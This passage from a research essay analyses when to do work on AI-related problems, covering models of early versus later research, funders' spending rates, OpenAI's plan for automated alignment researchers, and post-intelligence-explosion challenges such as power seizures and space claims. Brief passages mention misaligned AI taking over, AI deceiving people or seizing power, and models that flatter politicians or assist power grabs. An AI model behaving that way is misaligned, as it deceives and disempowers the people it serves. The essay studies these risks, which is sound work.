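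All the estimates came from members of one institute, who talked to one another and probably shared many assumptions. Colleagues elsewhere might have given numbers well outside these ranges. Cotton-Barratt thought better estimates would be valuable, because swapping one person's figures for another's could reverse the conclusion. The follow-up project that Kumar describes, which had a recommended grant of $119,670, was meant to produce them. The plan was to measure nearsightedness by looking at how well people had predicted what would help with future challenges. After a workshop in 2016, Cotton-Barratt thought the model should also separate worlds where one actor gains a decisive advantage through AI from worlds where nobody does. Nearly all research on claims in space is strategic, and Kumar says such models suit strategic work less well than technical research, where researchers can see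 whether they are making progress.

### If returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithm is doing "quite a bit of work". The anonymous-looking term 1/*x* is easy to vary. Suppose the value of one more unit falls as 1/*x*^*k*, so that *k* = 1 is the logarithmic case and a higher *k* means returns that diminish faster. With the median estimates, the direct-value model then gives:

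| *k* | Effect of ten times the total work on the value of a unit | Value of soon work relative to later work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | divides it by 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | divides it by 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | divides it by 100 | 33 |

Soon work therefore remains more valuable as long as returns diminish at least about half as fast as the logarithm implies. Assuming that returns diminish much faster gives absurd answers. If every ten researcher-years settled half of what was left, and S received 20 researcher-years against 200 for L, soon work would be worth some 86,000 times as much. Halving may fairly describe progress on a small, well-defined question, but it can't hold across a whole field.

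Progress could be modelled as something other than logarithmic. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an EA Forum post, notes that logarithmic progress follows only if a problem's importance and tractability stay the same however much work people have already put into it. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, another Forum post, considers researchers who can roughly tell which lines of inquiry are promising. If the promise of those lines ranges over many orders of magnitude, progress approaches a ceiling, which is worse than logarithmic but looks similar over a wide range of effort. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models an agent who brainstorms different approaches, whereas the threshold model treats all units of work as interchangeable.

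The case for soon work suffers more if the early scenario is hopeless. The logarithmic rule applies only above the bottom of the range. If no plausible solution takes less than 1,000 researcher-years, and the world will manage only 200 before AI arrives, one more researcher-year adds nothing. In an example from the Global Priorities Project, this happens because a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units. Work that must be done in sequence could have the same effect, as in the toy model where four pieces of alignment theory take 25 years each. The opposite exception also favours later work. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, effort that brings the total up to that level is unusually valuable, and only a distant deadline leaves time to reach it.

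### If the problems overlap or growth stops

Both models treat S and L as separate problems. When presenting the growth model, Cotton-Barratt says that this assumption is unrealistic and that he isn't sure which way it pushes the answer. Much of the work probably serves both. For example, a method designed to contain a dangerous system in 2025 may still be useful in 2055.

Suppose that work aimed at AI coming soon is half as useful, per unit, as work aimed at the later date if AI does come later. In the growth model, its value relative to later work then rises from 0.66 to 1.16, making it the more valuable of the two. If later work is also half as useful when AI comes soon, the ratio falls to about 0.87. However, work aimed at AI coming soon seems likely to carry over better than later work does. A finished result can still be used decades later, whereas a training programme that takes thirty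 years won't help if AI comes in ten. But work on AI coming soon could also harm the later effort. If it grew large and sounded confident, and AI then failed to appear, people might stop listening to warnings about the likelier later date. Cotton-Barratt thought researchers could guard against this.

Endless growth is the assumption that most clearly favours later work, as he acknowledges. Suppose work on L grows by 20% a year, then levels off for the last thirty years before the deadline. A unit that raises the total by 1% today then brings the plateau forward by only about 20 days. By the deadline the total is about 0.15% higher instead of 1%, so the unit is worth less than a sixth as much. If work on S is still growing at its own deadline, the growth model's result rises from 0.66 to about 4.3. Levelling off thirty years early is a strong assumption for a young field, but 20% annual growth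 for seventy years is a stronger one, because it would multiply the work about 350,000-fold.

### "Soon" ran to 2035

The soon scenario covered the twenty years to 2035, more than half of which had passed by late 2026. The probability term now depends heavily on which forecast one believes.

The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives by 2100. If it does, the median expert saw a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. That puts *p*(S)/*p*(L) below 0.5, and possibly not far from the 0.22 of 2015. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, which is a stricter standard than "roughly human-level". In October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a 25%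 chance that it comes after October 2036. The ratio would then be roughly 2.5. Ord's median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, which he repeated in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He gives a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so his ratio is perhaps a little under 1.

| Source of the probability | *p*(S)/*p*(L) | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
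| Future of Humanity Institute, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | below 0.5 | below 7.5 | below 1.5 |
| Ord, 2026 | about 0.9 | about 14 | about 2.7 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | about 2.5 | about 38 | about 7.5 |

Some forecasters expect AI sooner still. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows its development. Their main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that this finding concerns the automation of AI research and leaves open whether such AI would quickly master every other field, where data may be harder to collect. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He objects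 both to plans that need more time than that and to plans that fail if AI takes longer. His position is close to Cotton-Barratt's recommended portfolio of separate efforts.

The last three rows of the table change only the probability and keep the other estimates from 2015, which favours soon work. Ord suspects that people who specialise in AI risk already hedge strongly towards early AI, and may even be betting on it. If past work on S is now three times past work on L, reversing the old ratio, then even the Metaculus forecast gives only about 0.8 in the growth model. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related argument that some kinds of work have the most leverage if AI comes later.

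Ord has moved towards Cotton-Barratt's view of direct work. He now thinks that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which multiplies the value of working on them directly. He adds that in some cases this effect matters more than the chance that a project finishes too late.

For problems such as claims in space, the total *r* includes research by AI systems, which the 2015 estimates had little reason to count. The deadline for making AI safe is roughly the arrival of AI, so people have to do most of that work. But a treaty on other star systems might come years later, and AI systems could do most of the research for it. Suppose people put 200 researcher-years into the question before AI can help, and AI systems then add 10, 250 and 6,250 in three successive years, as in the earlier example. One more year of human work adds to a total of 200 if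 governments decide before the AI systems start, but to a total of 6,710 if they decide after the third year, which makes it worth about a thirty-fourth as much. With logarithmic returns and equal relevance, the space group should prepare for the earlier decision even if the chance that governments decide that early is only about 3%.

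## 2022 to 2024: How fast to spend, and whether to wait for AI researchers

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at an early date with work aimed at a later one. Funders also have to decide how much to spend each year and how much to save for later work. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer tentatively concluded in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022) that funders of work on AI risk should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most about 3%.

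A serious argument for spending slowly came from patient philanthropy, the idea that donors who care about the distant future may do more good by investing their money and giving it away much later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 that grows at 5% a year to $17 million after 200 years.

A deadline weakens this argument. Suppose money is useful only before AGI arrives, and a dollar buys the same amount of progress whenever someone spends it. At a 5% return, saving for another year is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving that year is below about 4.8%. Assuming the chance is the same every year, an even chance of AGI within 28 years means about 2.4% a year, so the donor should save, while an even chance within eight years means 8.3% a year, so the donor should spend.

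### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and saves the rest. The stock of research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal contacts or laws.

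Let *M* be the funder's money, *i* the rate at which unspent money grows, *x* the yearly spending on research and *y* the yearly spending on influence. Then

change in *M* per year = *i* × *M* − *x* − *y*

The stock of research, *R*, follows

change in *R* per year = *x*^η × *R*^α + λ × *R*

The exponent η sets how fast returns to a year's spending diminish. Cook and Corlouer use 0.3, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. The exponent α sets how existing research affects the cost of new research, and λ is the rate at which old research gains or loses value. Influence follows a similar equation, with an extra factor for competition. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar bought 60% as much influence over AI developers in 2022 as in 2015, and that it will eventually buy 2% as much.

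Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (*S*), which determines the chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped, so one more unit of preparedness adds about 6.5 times as much to the chance of success when that chance is 50% as when it is 4%. With logarithmic returns, as in Cotton-Barratt's models, the first units of work are instead worth the most. Under the S-shaped curve, a poor funder may do best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, while a rich one should spend enough to reach it immediately.

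Finally, the funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. If Q(*t*) is the chance of success at time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving then, the funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

*U* = ∫ Q(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−*d* × *t*) d*t*

This is the chance of success averaged over all possible dates, with later dates counting for slightly less. The discount rate *d*, set at 2% a year, covers other catastrophes and surprises that would make the work useless.

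### Ord's effects in the equations

Cook and Corlouer represent nearsightedness with λ, the yearly rate at which early research loses relevance. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050, which implies a loss of roughly 3% to 12% a year. They used 3%, the lowest rate in that range. At that rate, research keeps 41% of its value after thirty years, whereas Ord found a tenth plausible. At 12% a year, it would keep under 3%.

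Growth appears as *i*, which covers investment returns and money from new donors. It starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. Self-improvement has no term of its own, but skilled researchers count as part of *R*. Course setting is missing because the funder in the model cannot discover that it has been paying for the wrong research.

The parameter α is meant to represent serial depth. If α is negative, research gets more expensive as the field advances, and a few hard problems hold everyone up. If α is positive, earlier results open up more questions that people can work on at once. The best spending rate was higher in both cases than when α was zero, and Cook and Corlouer could not readily explain the higher rate when α was negative.

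But α doesn't capture Ord's skyscraper very well, because it sets no minimum time for any stage. The exponent η captures it better. If η is 0.3, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $1 billion in the tenth year, ignoring any loss of relevance. Even if the savings doubled in the meantime, steady spending would produce four times as much. Much of the case against waiting therefore depends on the value of 0.3, which is a guess.

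Their second, simpler model is closer to Ord's choice between direct and meta-level work. A community has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, and it can use up some of this stock on direct work, half of which goes out of date in about 17 months. The community should at first use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. This largely agrees with Ord. The faster spending in the main model doesn't contradict him, because much of the money there buys trained researchers and political contacts.

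### What the model recommended

The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, with the improvement in *U* over spending a constant 4% a year in brackets. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived immediately. The bottom row shows ranges where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
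|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, because there is no later date to save for, but more saving if AGI is decades away. This is probably because the funder in the later case starts on the flat part of the curve and needs a larger fortune to get off it. In the hard case with a 2050 median, though, the best schedule is only about 2% better than the constant rate.

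The highest rates also depend on the funder being sure of the inputs. On 29 November 2022, Cook and Corlouer added a simulation in which nearly all the inputs were uncertain, and the best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before the change and 6% after. These figures come from a small number of samples, but they are much closer than 35% to the rates at which funders were already spending.

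The main results assume that AGI arrives without notice. Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a recognisable warning that AGI is coming within a known time. If the funder can spend 10% of its money during a six-month warning, *U* rises by 36%. If it can spend 20% over a year, *U* rises by 56%.

In this model, research already done makes a warning more useful than a large reserve does. They assumed that last-minute research responds very weakly to money, so doubling the budget during the warning would speed up research by under 4%. Doubling the amount of research already done would make the last-minute work 23% more productive. They report that a warning raises the best spending rate before it arrives, but when presenting the November simulation they expected the rate to be higher without a warning. So it isn't clear whether a funder who expects a warning should spend more or less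 today.

### Guesses, gaps and the collapse of FTX

The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". The solver doesn't always find the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer think the model's most serious weakness is that it leaves out research that other people do without the funder's money, especially if AGI is far away.

Money left over when AGI arrives also has no value in the model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another model of when to give, values that money at the logarithm of the amount. The difference matters for the group that studies claims in space, which may need most of its money after AGI arrives.

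The inputs went out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He lost that fortune when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In Cook and Corlouer's test, halving the starting money lowers *U* by about 31%. They had also based the 20% growth rate on an increase from $10 billion in 2015, and without Bankman-Fried's money the same calculation gives only about 6%. When they tried a growth rate of 5%, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the actual one. Their advice to spend faster therefore probably still holds, although the exact percentages are out of date.

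Forecasts have moved in the other direction. The shortest timeline in the table had a median eight years away, while the Metaculus median in October 2026 was four years away.

Another stated limit, which became more important later, is that the model treats safety research and AI progress as independent, so better AI never makes the research easier. Cook and Corlouer suggested that users who expected help from AI could set higher returns to spending during the warning period. They set these returns very low themselves, because they expected panic, secrecy and too few people with access to the systems. People who plan to wait for AI researchers are in effect betting that the returns will be very high.

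### How waiting for AI researchers became an option

The idea of leaving research to AI became a company's plan in August 2022, when OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed building an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. People would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing it, on the theory that judging a piece of alignment research is much easier than producing it.

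OpenAI didn't know when its models would be good enough to help with alignment, so it thought it important to start early rather than wait. It also admitted that the weakest model able to help might already be too dangerous to use if people hadn't aligned it properly. In that case, people would have to solve alignment before the model could help them with it.

In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes examines the more general temptation to leave work until late. "Endgame safety" is the safety work that people do just before powerful AGI arrives, or even afterward. Byrnes agrees that some of it is unavoidable, since nobody can check AGI's source code for bugs until the code exists. He first criticizes the argument that because this late work is so important, AGI should come sooner so that people can start it.

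He replies that bringing AGI forward by some number of years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for that long and then go back to work. Working through those years and continuing afterwards dominates waiting, because it is never worse and usually better.

Suppose five researchers have ten years, of which the last two are the endgame. If they hibernate for the first eight, they do ten researcher-years of late work. Staying awake would add forty researcher-years of early work. Even if an early year is worth only a tenth of a late one, they would then achieve the equivalent of fourteen researcher-years of late work.

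But researchers who put off a question can do other work in the meantime. They could spend the forty years on recruiting, and if each of those years brought in half a late researcher-year on average, they would end up with thirty late researcher-years. The hibernation argument shows only that early work on a question is worth more than nothing. To choose early work, the researchers need to know that it is worth more than their other uses of the time.

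Other uses for the time are easy to find, even within alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues complain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting directions than researchers, so time spent on one is lost to the others. The dominance argument fails for money too, because a funder can't spend a dollar now and still have it in the endgame. It can also fail if early work does harm. Byrnes himself keeps some of his ideas about AGI private because publishing them might bring AGI closer if they are right.

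Byrnes had named Rohin Shah as holding a more sensible version of the view. Shah objected that hardly anyone seriously believes the version Byrnes refutes. In the more sensible version, an earlier endgame might be slower, because less spare computing power would have built up for AGI to use. Byrnes replied that this argument depends on guessing which obstacles to AGI will be overcome first.

He separately argues against moving resources from early to late work, for several reasons that don't depend on hibernation. Late researchers will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may release AGI first. They may see a failure clearly but not know how to fix it, or find that the only fix is to throw out the whole design. Forming new concepts and persuading other people to accept them can each take years. A team that hires a hundred times as many people will end up with many who are less able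 or need long training.

AI researchers would weaken some of these reasons more than others. A company can copy a trained AI system instead of recruiting people, so the hiring problem mostly disappears. But persuading people is still slow, and a company that has nearly finished one design for AGI is still unlikely to start again. One reader of the essay added that late AI labour might go to the wrong work. If one of three leading companies puts its AI researchers on safety, a third of the automated research is safety research. Two years later there might be eight leading companies, and safety's share would fall to an eighth.

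### OpenAI's plan and what came of it

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team that would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told Filan (2023), in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that some version of the plan had an 85% chance of succeeding. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Fortune (2024) reported that several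 more safety researchers, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had left by August.

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to interpret the promise. It could have meant 20% every year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the fourth year. A plan that leaves most of the work until late depends on someone handing over most of the resources late. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder keeps the savings in its own account. A company's promise of future computing power is much less secure, particularly if the company needs the same chips for its products.

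The amount of late labour also depends on how much of the work people still do themselves. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, to get up to a thousand times as much research. If AI does its share almost instantly and the remaining tasks still take people as long as before, output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of the original working time that AI takes over. In three months, a team of 25 would do 6,250 researcher-years of work if AI took over 99.9% of that time (a factor of 1,000), and 125 if it took over 95% (a factor of 20). Leike thought that people should always have some part in the process, and the time they spend checking could determine which figure is closer to the actual output.

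Part of the plan has since gone ahead elsewhere. Leike and Kirchner contributed to the paper by Wen and colleagues, in which AI agents did better than human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic announced that work in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In August Anthropic tested agents on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic called the results early positive signals, but had not tested whether the gains last through extensive further training. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). That is about nine months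 after Leike's team was supposed to have solved the whole problem.

In the August tests, the agents could check whether a method worked by looking at its benchmark score. The group studying claims in space has no such score to show whether a division of star systems is fair, so AI researchers may take longer to become useful there, and people will find it harder to tell when they are useful.

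## March 2025: Which challenges after an intelligence explosion can wait

OpenAI planned to hand alignment research over to AI systems. Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would hand over nearly everything else as well once it was safe to do so. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the reasoning behind this view as a dilemma, which runs roughly as follows:

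1. The other challenges arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it takes over, and the other challenges no longer matter.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other challenges.
4. So nobody needs to work now on anything except alignment.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first premise for some challenges and the third for others. One problem with the third is that it doesn't specify who will use the AI. An AI that obeys a would-be dictator is aligned with that person but won't protect anyone else from them.

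They don't address the second premise in their reply, although their discussion of digital minds gives a reason to doubt it. An AI with some legal rights might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, because it could pursue its goals openly. But rights could also make a takeover easier by giving AI systems more power to start with. Since the treatment of digital minds could change the chance of a takeover, a sceptic can't assume that their treatment matters only if alignment succeeds.

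### Challenges that arrive before capable help

AI might become good at distorting public debate before it is any good at helping governments deal with the distortion. Seizures of power could also come early. A group inside a government or an AI company might use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control. That group would then own superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come sooner than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI that helps people who already hold power has an easier task. The task does seem easier, but we still don't know how many people will try to seize power.

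A sceptic could accept all this, add seizures of power to the short list of things that can't wait, and still leave claims on other star systems for later. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own proposals supports this delay. Governments could agree to ban settlement probes beyond the Solar System, either for now or unless they have wide approval, which would give people time to work out the rules with superintelligent help.

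Such a ban only has to last until the research and negotiations are finished, but everyone who can launch probes has to obey it. If ten governments and companies could launch probes, and each had an independent 5% chance per year of breaking the ban, the ban would have a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 36% chance of lasting two.

### Precedents, delays and the people in charge

Other challenges arrive late, but some of the useful work on them is possible only early. For example, the norms countries adopt now on autonomous weapons could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also thought major new agreements on outer space were likely by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged. A rule on asteroid mining could become the model for claims on whole star systems, though hardly anyone is thinking seriously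 about star systems yet.

Setting rules early matters more when early gains last. Russia's territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of the modern state's power to that land. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first built large industries in space could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. If international law already forbade exclusive claims in space, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

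Slow procedures are another reason to start early. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that much if people still have to meet and persuade one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's covid vaccine. An American regulator held its meeting on the vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. If technology were advancing ten times faster than usual, a one-month delay would allow as much technological change as ten months do today.

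People also take years to train. If they stay in control, their decisions will depend partly on what they already know, and they may not have time to catch up once an explosion is under way. Leaders are just as hard to replace quickly. If an explosion lasts two years and begins at a random point in a president's four-year term, there is an even chance that no election falls within it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start working now to get responsible leaders into the posts that will matter, in companies as well as governments.

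### A deal to sign before anyone knows the winner

Some agreements are possible only while the parties don't know who will end up with power. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty the veil of ignorance, a phrase the philosopher John Rawls made famous. In their example, the United States and China each promise that if they reach superintelligence first, they will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries could accept this deal, because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

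This is true for a risk-averse country. Suppose it values a share *s* of the world's resources at √*s*, so each extra slice is worth less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, also gains from the deal, since a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and the gamble only 0.80. But a risk-neutral country, which values a share at exactly *s*, gets 0.20 either way and has no reason to sign.

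Most people are more averse to risk than the square root implies. Economists measure risk aversion with an index that is 0 for someone who is risk-neutral and 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1, and that US federal cost-benefit guidelines use 1.4. But these figures describe people's attitudes to their own wealth. A person with a billion dollars may hardly notice a second billion, whereas a government that wants to spread its ideology across the galaxy may value the last star system about as much as the first. A government that mainly wants to dominate its rival may even prefer the gamble, so the argument is weakest for the leaders whose victory would be most dangerous.

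Such a government might still sign if the race itself were dangerous. If racing had a 10% chance of ending in disaster for both sides, a country's 20% chance of winning would fall to 18%, and a guaranteed 20% share would be better even without any aversion to risk. Cooperation could also make the total much larger, so a smaller share could be worth more than what a country could expect to win by competing.

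The two sides must also roughly agree on their chances of winning. With square-root values, a country that thinks it has an 80% chance will accept no less than 64% of the total, because √0.64 is 0.8. If both countries are that confident, they demand 128% between them, and no deal is possible. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each would settle for 49%, so a deal is just possible.

The next table shows how the room for a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead, assuming square-root values and agreement about the odds.

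| Leading side's chance of winning | Smallest guaranteed share it would accept | Most it would leave its rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | nothing |

Well before the race ends, the weaker side has lost most of what it could hope for. If diplomats wait for clear evidence that superintelligence is close, that evidence may also show which side is winning.

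I think... enforcement is harder still.

The winner has as little reason to keep an old promise as to make a new one, so signing a deal early achieves nothing unless something binds the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that making such promises credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. If the deal relies on AI for enforcement, the parties must sign before the race is decided, but the means of enforcement may not exist until late in the race. The period in which both are possible could be short or nonexistent.

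The same reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clearer who could gain that power through AI, those people will have a reason to resist any limits.

### Changing when the help comes and who gets it

The remaining reason to start early comes closest to the sceptic's view, because it assumes that AI will do much of the work. People can still influence how soon that help comes. They could collect data for training a model on a particular subject, write well-defined questions for it, or build the software it needs to work on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting this help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful.

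For the group studying claims in space, getting AI help a week earlier might add more than the group's own ten researcher-years of work. Suppose AI systems will have done 250 researcher-years of work on the subject by the time governments decide, and that this total is growing 25-fold a year. Getting the same help a week earlier would then add about 6%, or 16 researcher-years. But gaining that week is difficult, and general progress in AI may affect the timing far more than any collection of documents on space law.

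MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the intelligence explosion itself sooner. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the explosion might be slower at its peak. But an earlier start would also mean that treaties and elections have to happen sooner. Steven Byrnes objects that hurrying AGI throws away years of preparation, and his objection applies here too.

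AI help may not reach the people who need it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper, civil servants in sensitive posts in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change purchasing rules and train staff in advance. Distrust may be harder to fix. Officials already choose advisers partly for loyalty and ideology, and they may ignore good advice from an AI for the same reasons.

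The advice could also be bad if a company built a model that flatters a politician and helps with any selfish plan, rather than one that questions the politician's assumptions and refuses to assist a power grab. If only the heads of a few AI companies had superintelligent advice, everyone else would struggle to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

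### What can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the sceptic about some kinds of work. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today makes a real difference only until the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late in the period of rapid progress.

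Even there, they want at least a few people to become experts, because these technologies could affect other challenges. For example, if a government could use preference-shaping technology to make its citizens content with a dictatorship, people trying to prevent seizures of power would want to know roughly when to expect that technology. A few experts could notice such a connection early and work out whether anything needs to be done now. In Ord's terms, this is research for course setting.

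### Closing windows and Ord's five effects

Some of these grounds restate effects that Ord described in 2014, and others have no counterpart among the five.

| Ground for early work | Closest of Ord's effects | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge arrives before AI can help | Nearsightedness, in a weaker form | The deadline is near, as in Cotton-Barratt's "soon" scenario |
| Early precedents last | None | The choice disappears |
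| Treaties are slow | Serial depth | Negotiation sets the minimum time, where Ord had research in mind |
| People need training | Self-improvement | Training has to finish before events speed up |
| Rivals can agree only before they know the winner | None | Better information removes the reason to agree |
| Early work brings AI help sooner | Growth and course setting | The later workers are AI systems |
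| Early work changes who gets AI help | None | The same amount of labour serves different people |

A closing window differs from course setting and growth, where late work still has some value. If the space group redirects a field halfway through its work, it gets half the benefit, and if it recruits late, it still gets some recruits. But once a treaty is closed to changes, even a million AI researchers with a perfect draft can't change it.

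Behind the veil of ignorance, nearsightedness is an advantage. Ord's researcher wastes her decade because she can't see what the future will look like, but two rivals can agree to share power only because they can't see it either.

However, a closing window doesn't automatically justify early research. If early work is a tenth as relevant as late work, which Ord found plausible, it is the better choice only if the window has a more than 90% chance of closing before the late work is ready. If waiting also brings ten times as much labour, and returns don't diminish, that chance must be more than 99%.

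### Acting early without much early research

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend actions, which don't have to pass that test. Rivals can promise to share power, and a ministry can change its software rules, without ten years of research on who should own other star systems. Early research matters more for setting precedents, because someone has to know which ones to set, and for preparing the questions and data that would make AI useful sooner.

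Mistakes in early action are usually harder to undo than mistakes in early research. People can ignore a mistaken legal code written by the space group, but everyone has to live with the same mistake once diplomats put it into a treaty that lasts sixty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest some protection against this. Restrictions on claiming resources in space could be temporary, or could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

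They also propose requiring a high degree of international consensus for missions beyond the Solar System. Such a clause does not decide who gets what, so its drafters need to know much less. The space group might spend one or two of its ten years drafting the clause and looking for loopholes, and most of the rest persuading governments to adopt it. If the clause holds, AI systems could then do the research on fair division.

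MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of this preparation has little downside if an intelligence explosion never comes. They compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. Some of the preparation has a bigger downside than they suggest, since a diplomat who uses political favours on distant stars can't use them on something else.

### The windows in December 2026

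The expectation of new space agreements around 2027 came from the *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* by UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office. It described 2027 as pivotal because work on space resources, lunar activities and the long-term sustainability of space would converge that year, and it argued for a large conference. A later draft, UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, proposed a July 2027 conference with space resources among its topics.

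In June 2026 the UN's space committee failed to agree on whether to hold the conference. Many states were in favour, but the committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus (Martinez 2026, *COPUOS at a turning point*). It couldn't adopt its own report either, so it had no agreed schedule for 2027. Its members had spent part of the session arguing over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China wanted to keep. The chair proposed deciding on the conference by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects in time, and then taking the outcome to the General Assembly (United Nations 2026, transcript of *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting*).

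Work on mining and other uses of space resources has gone further. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026) records a plan for a consolidated draft by early September 2026, up to six more meetings, and consensus by 2027. The draft contains only "initial recommended principles", which would be much weaker than a treaty. Four proposed principles still lacked a common understanding in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). One open point was whether extracting resources counts as national appropriation.

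A major new space agreement by 2027 therefore looks unlikely, which probably gives the space group longer to promote its clause. MacAskill and Moorhouse had hoped that diplomats might not object to a clause on missions beyond the Solar System, because so few people were paying attention to the subject. That now seems optimistic, since the committee can't agree on the phrase "developing countries". The delay could also do harm, because if companies start mining asteroids before governments agree on anything, their practice may become the precedent.

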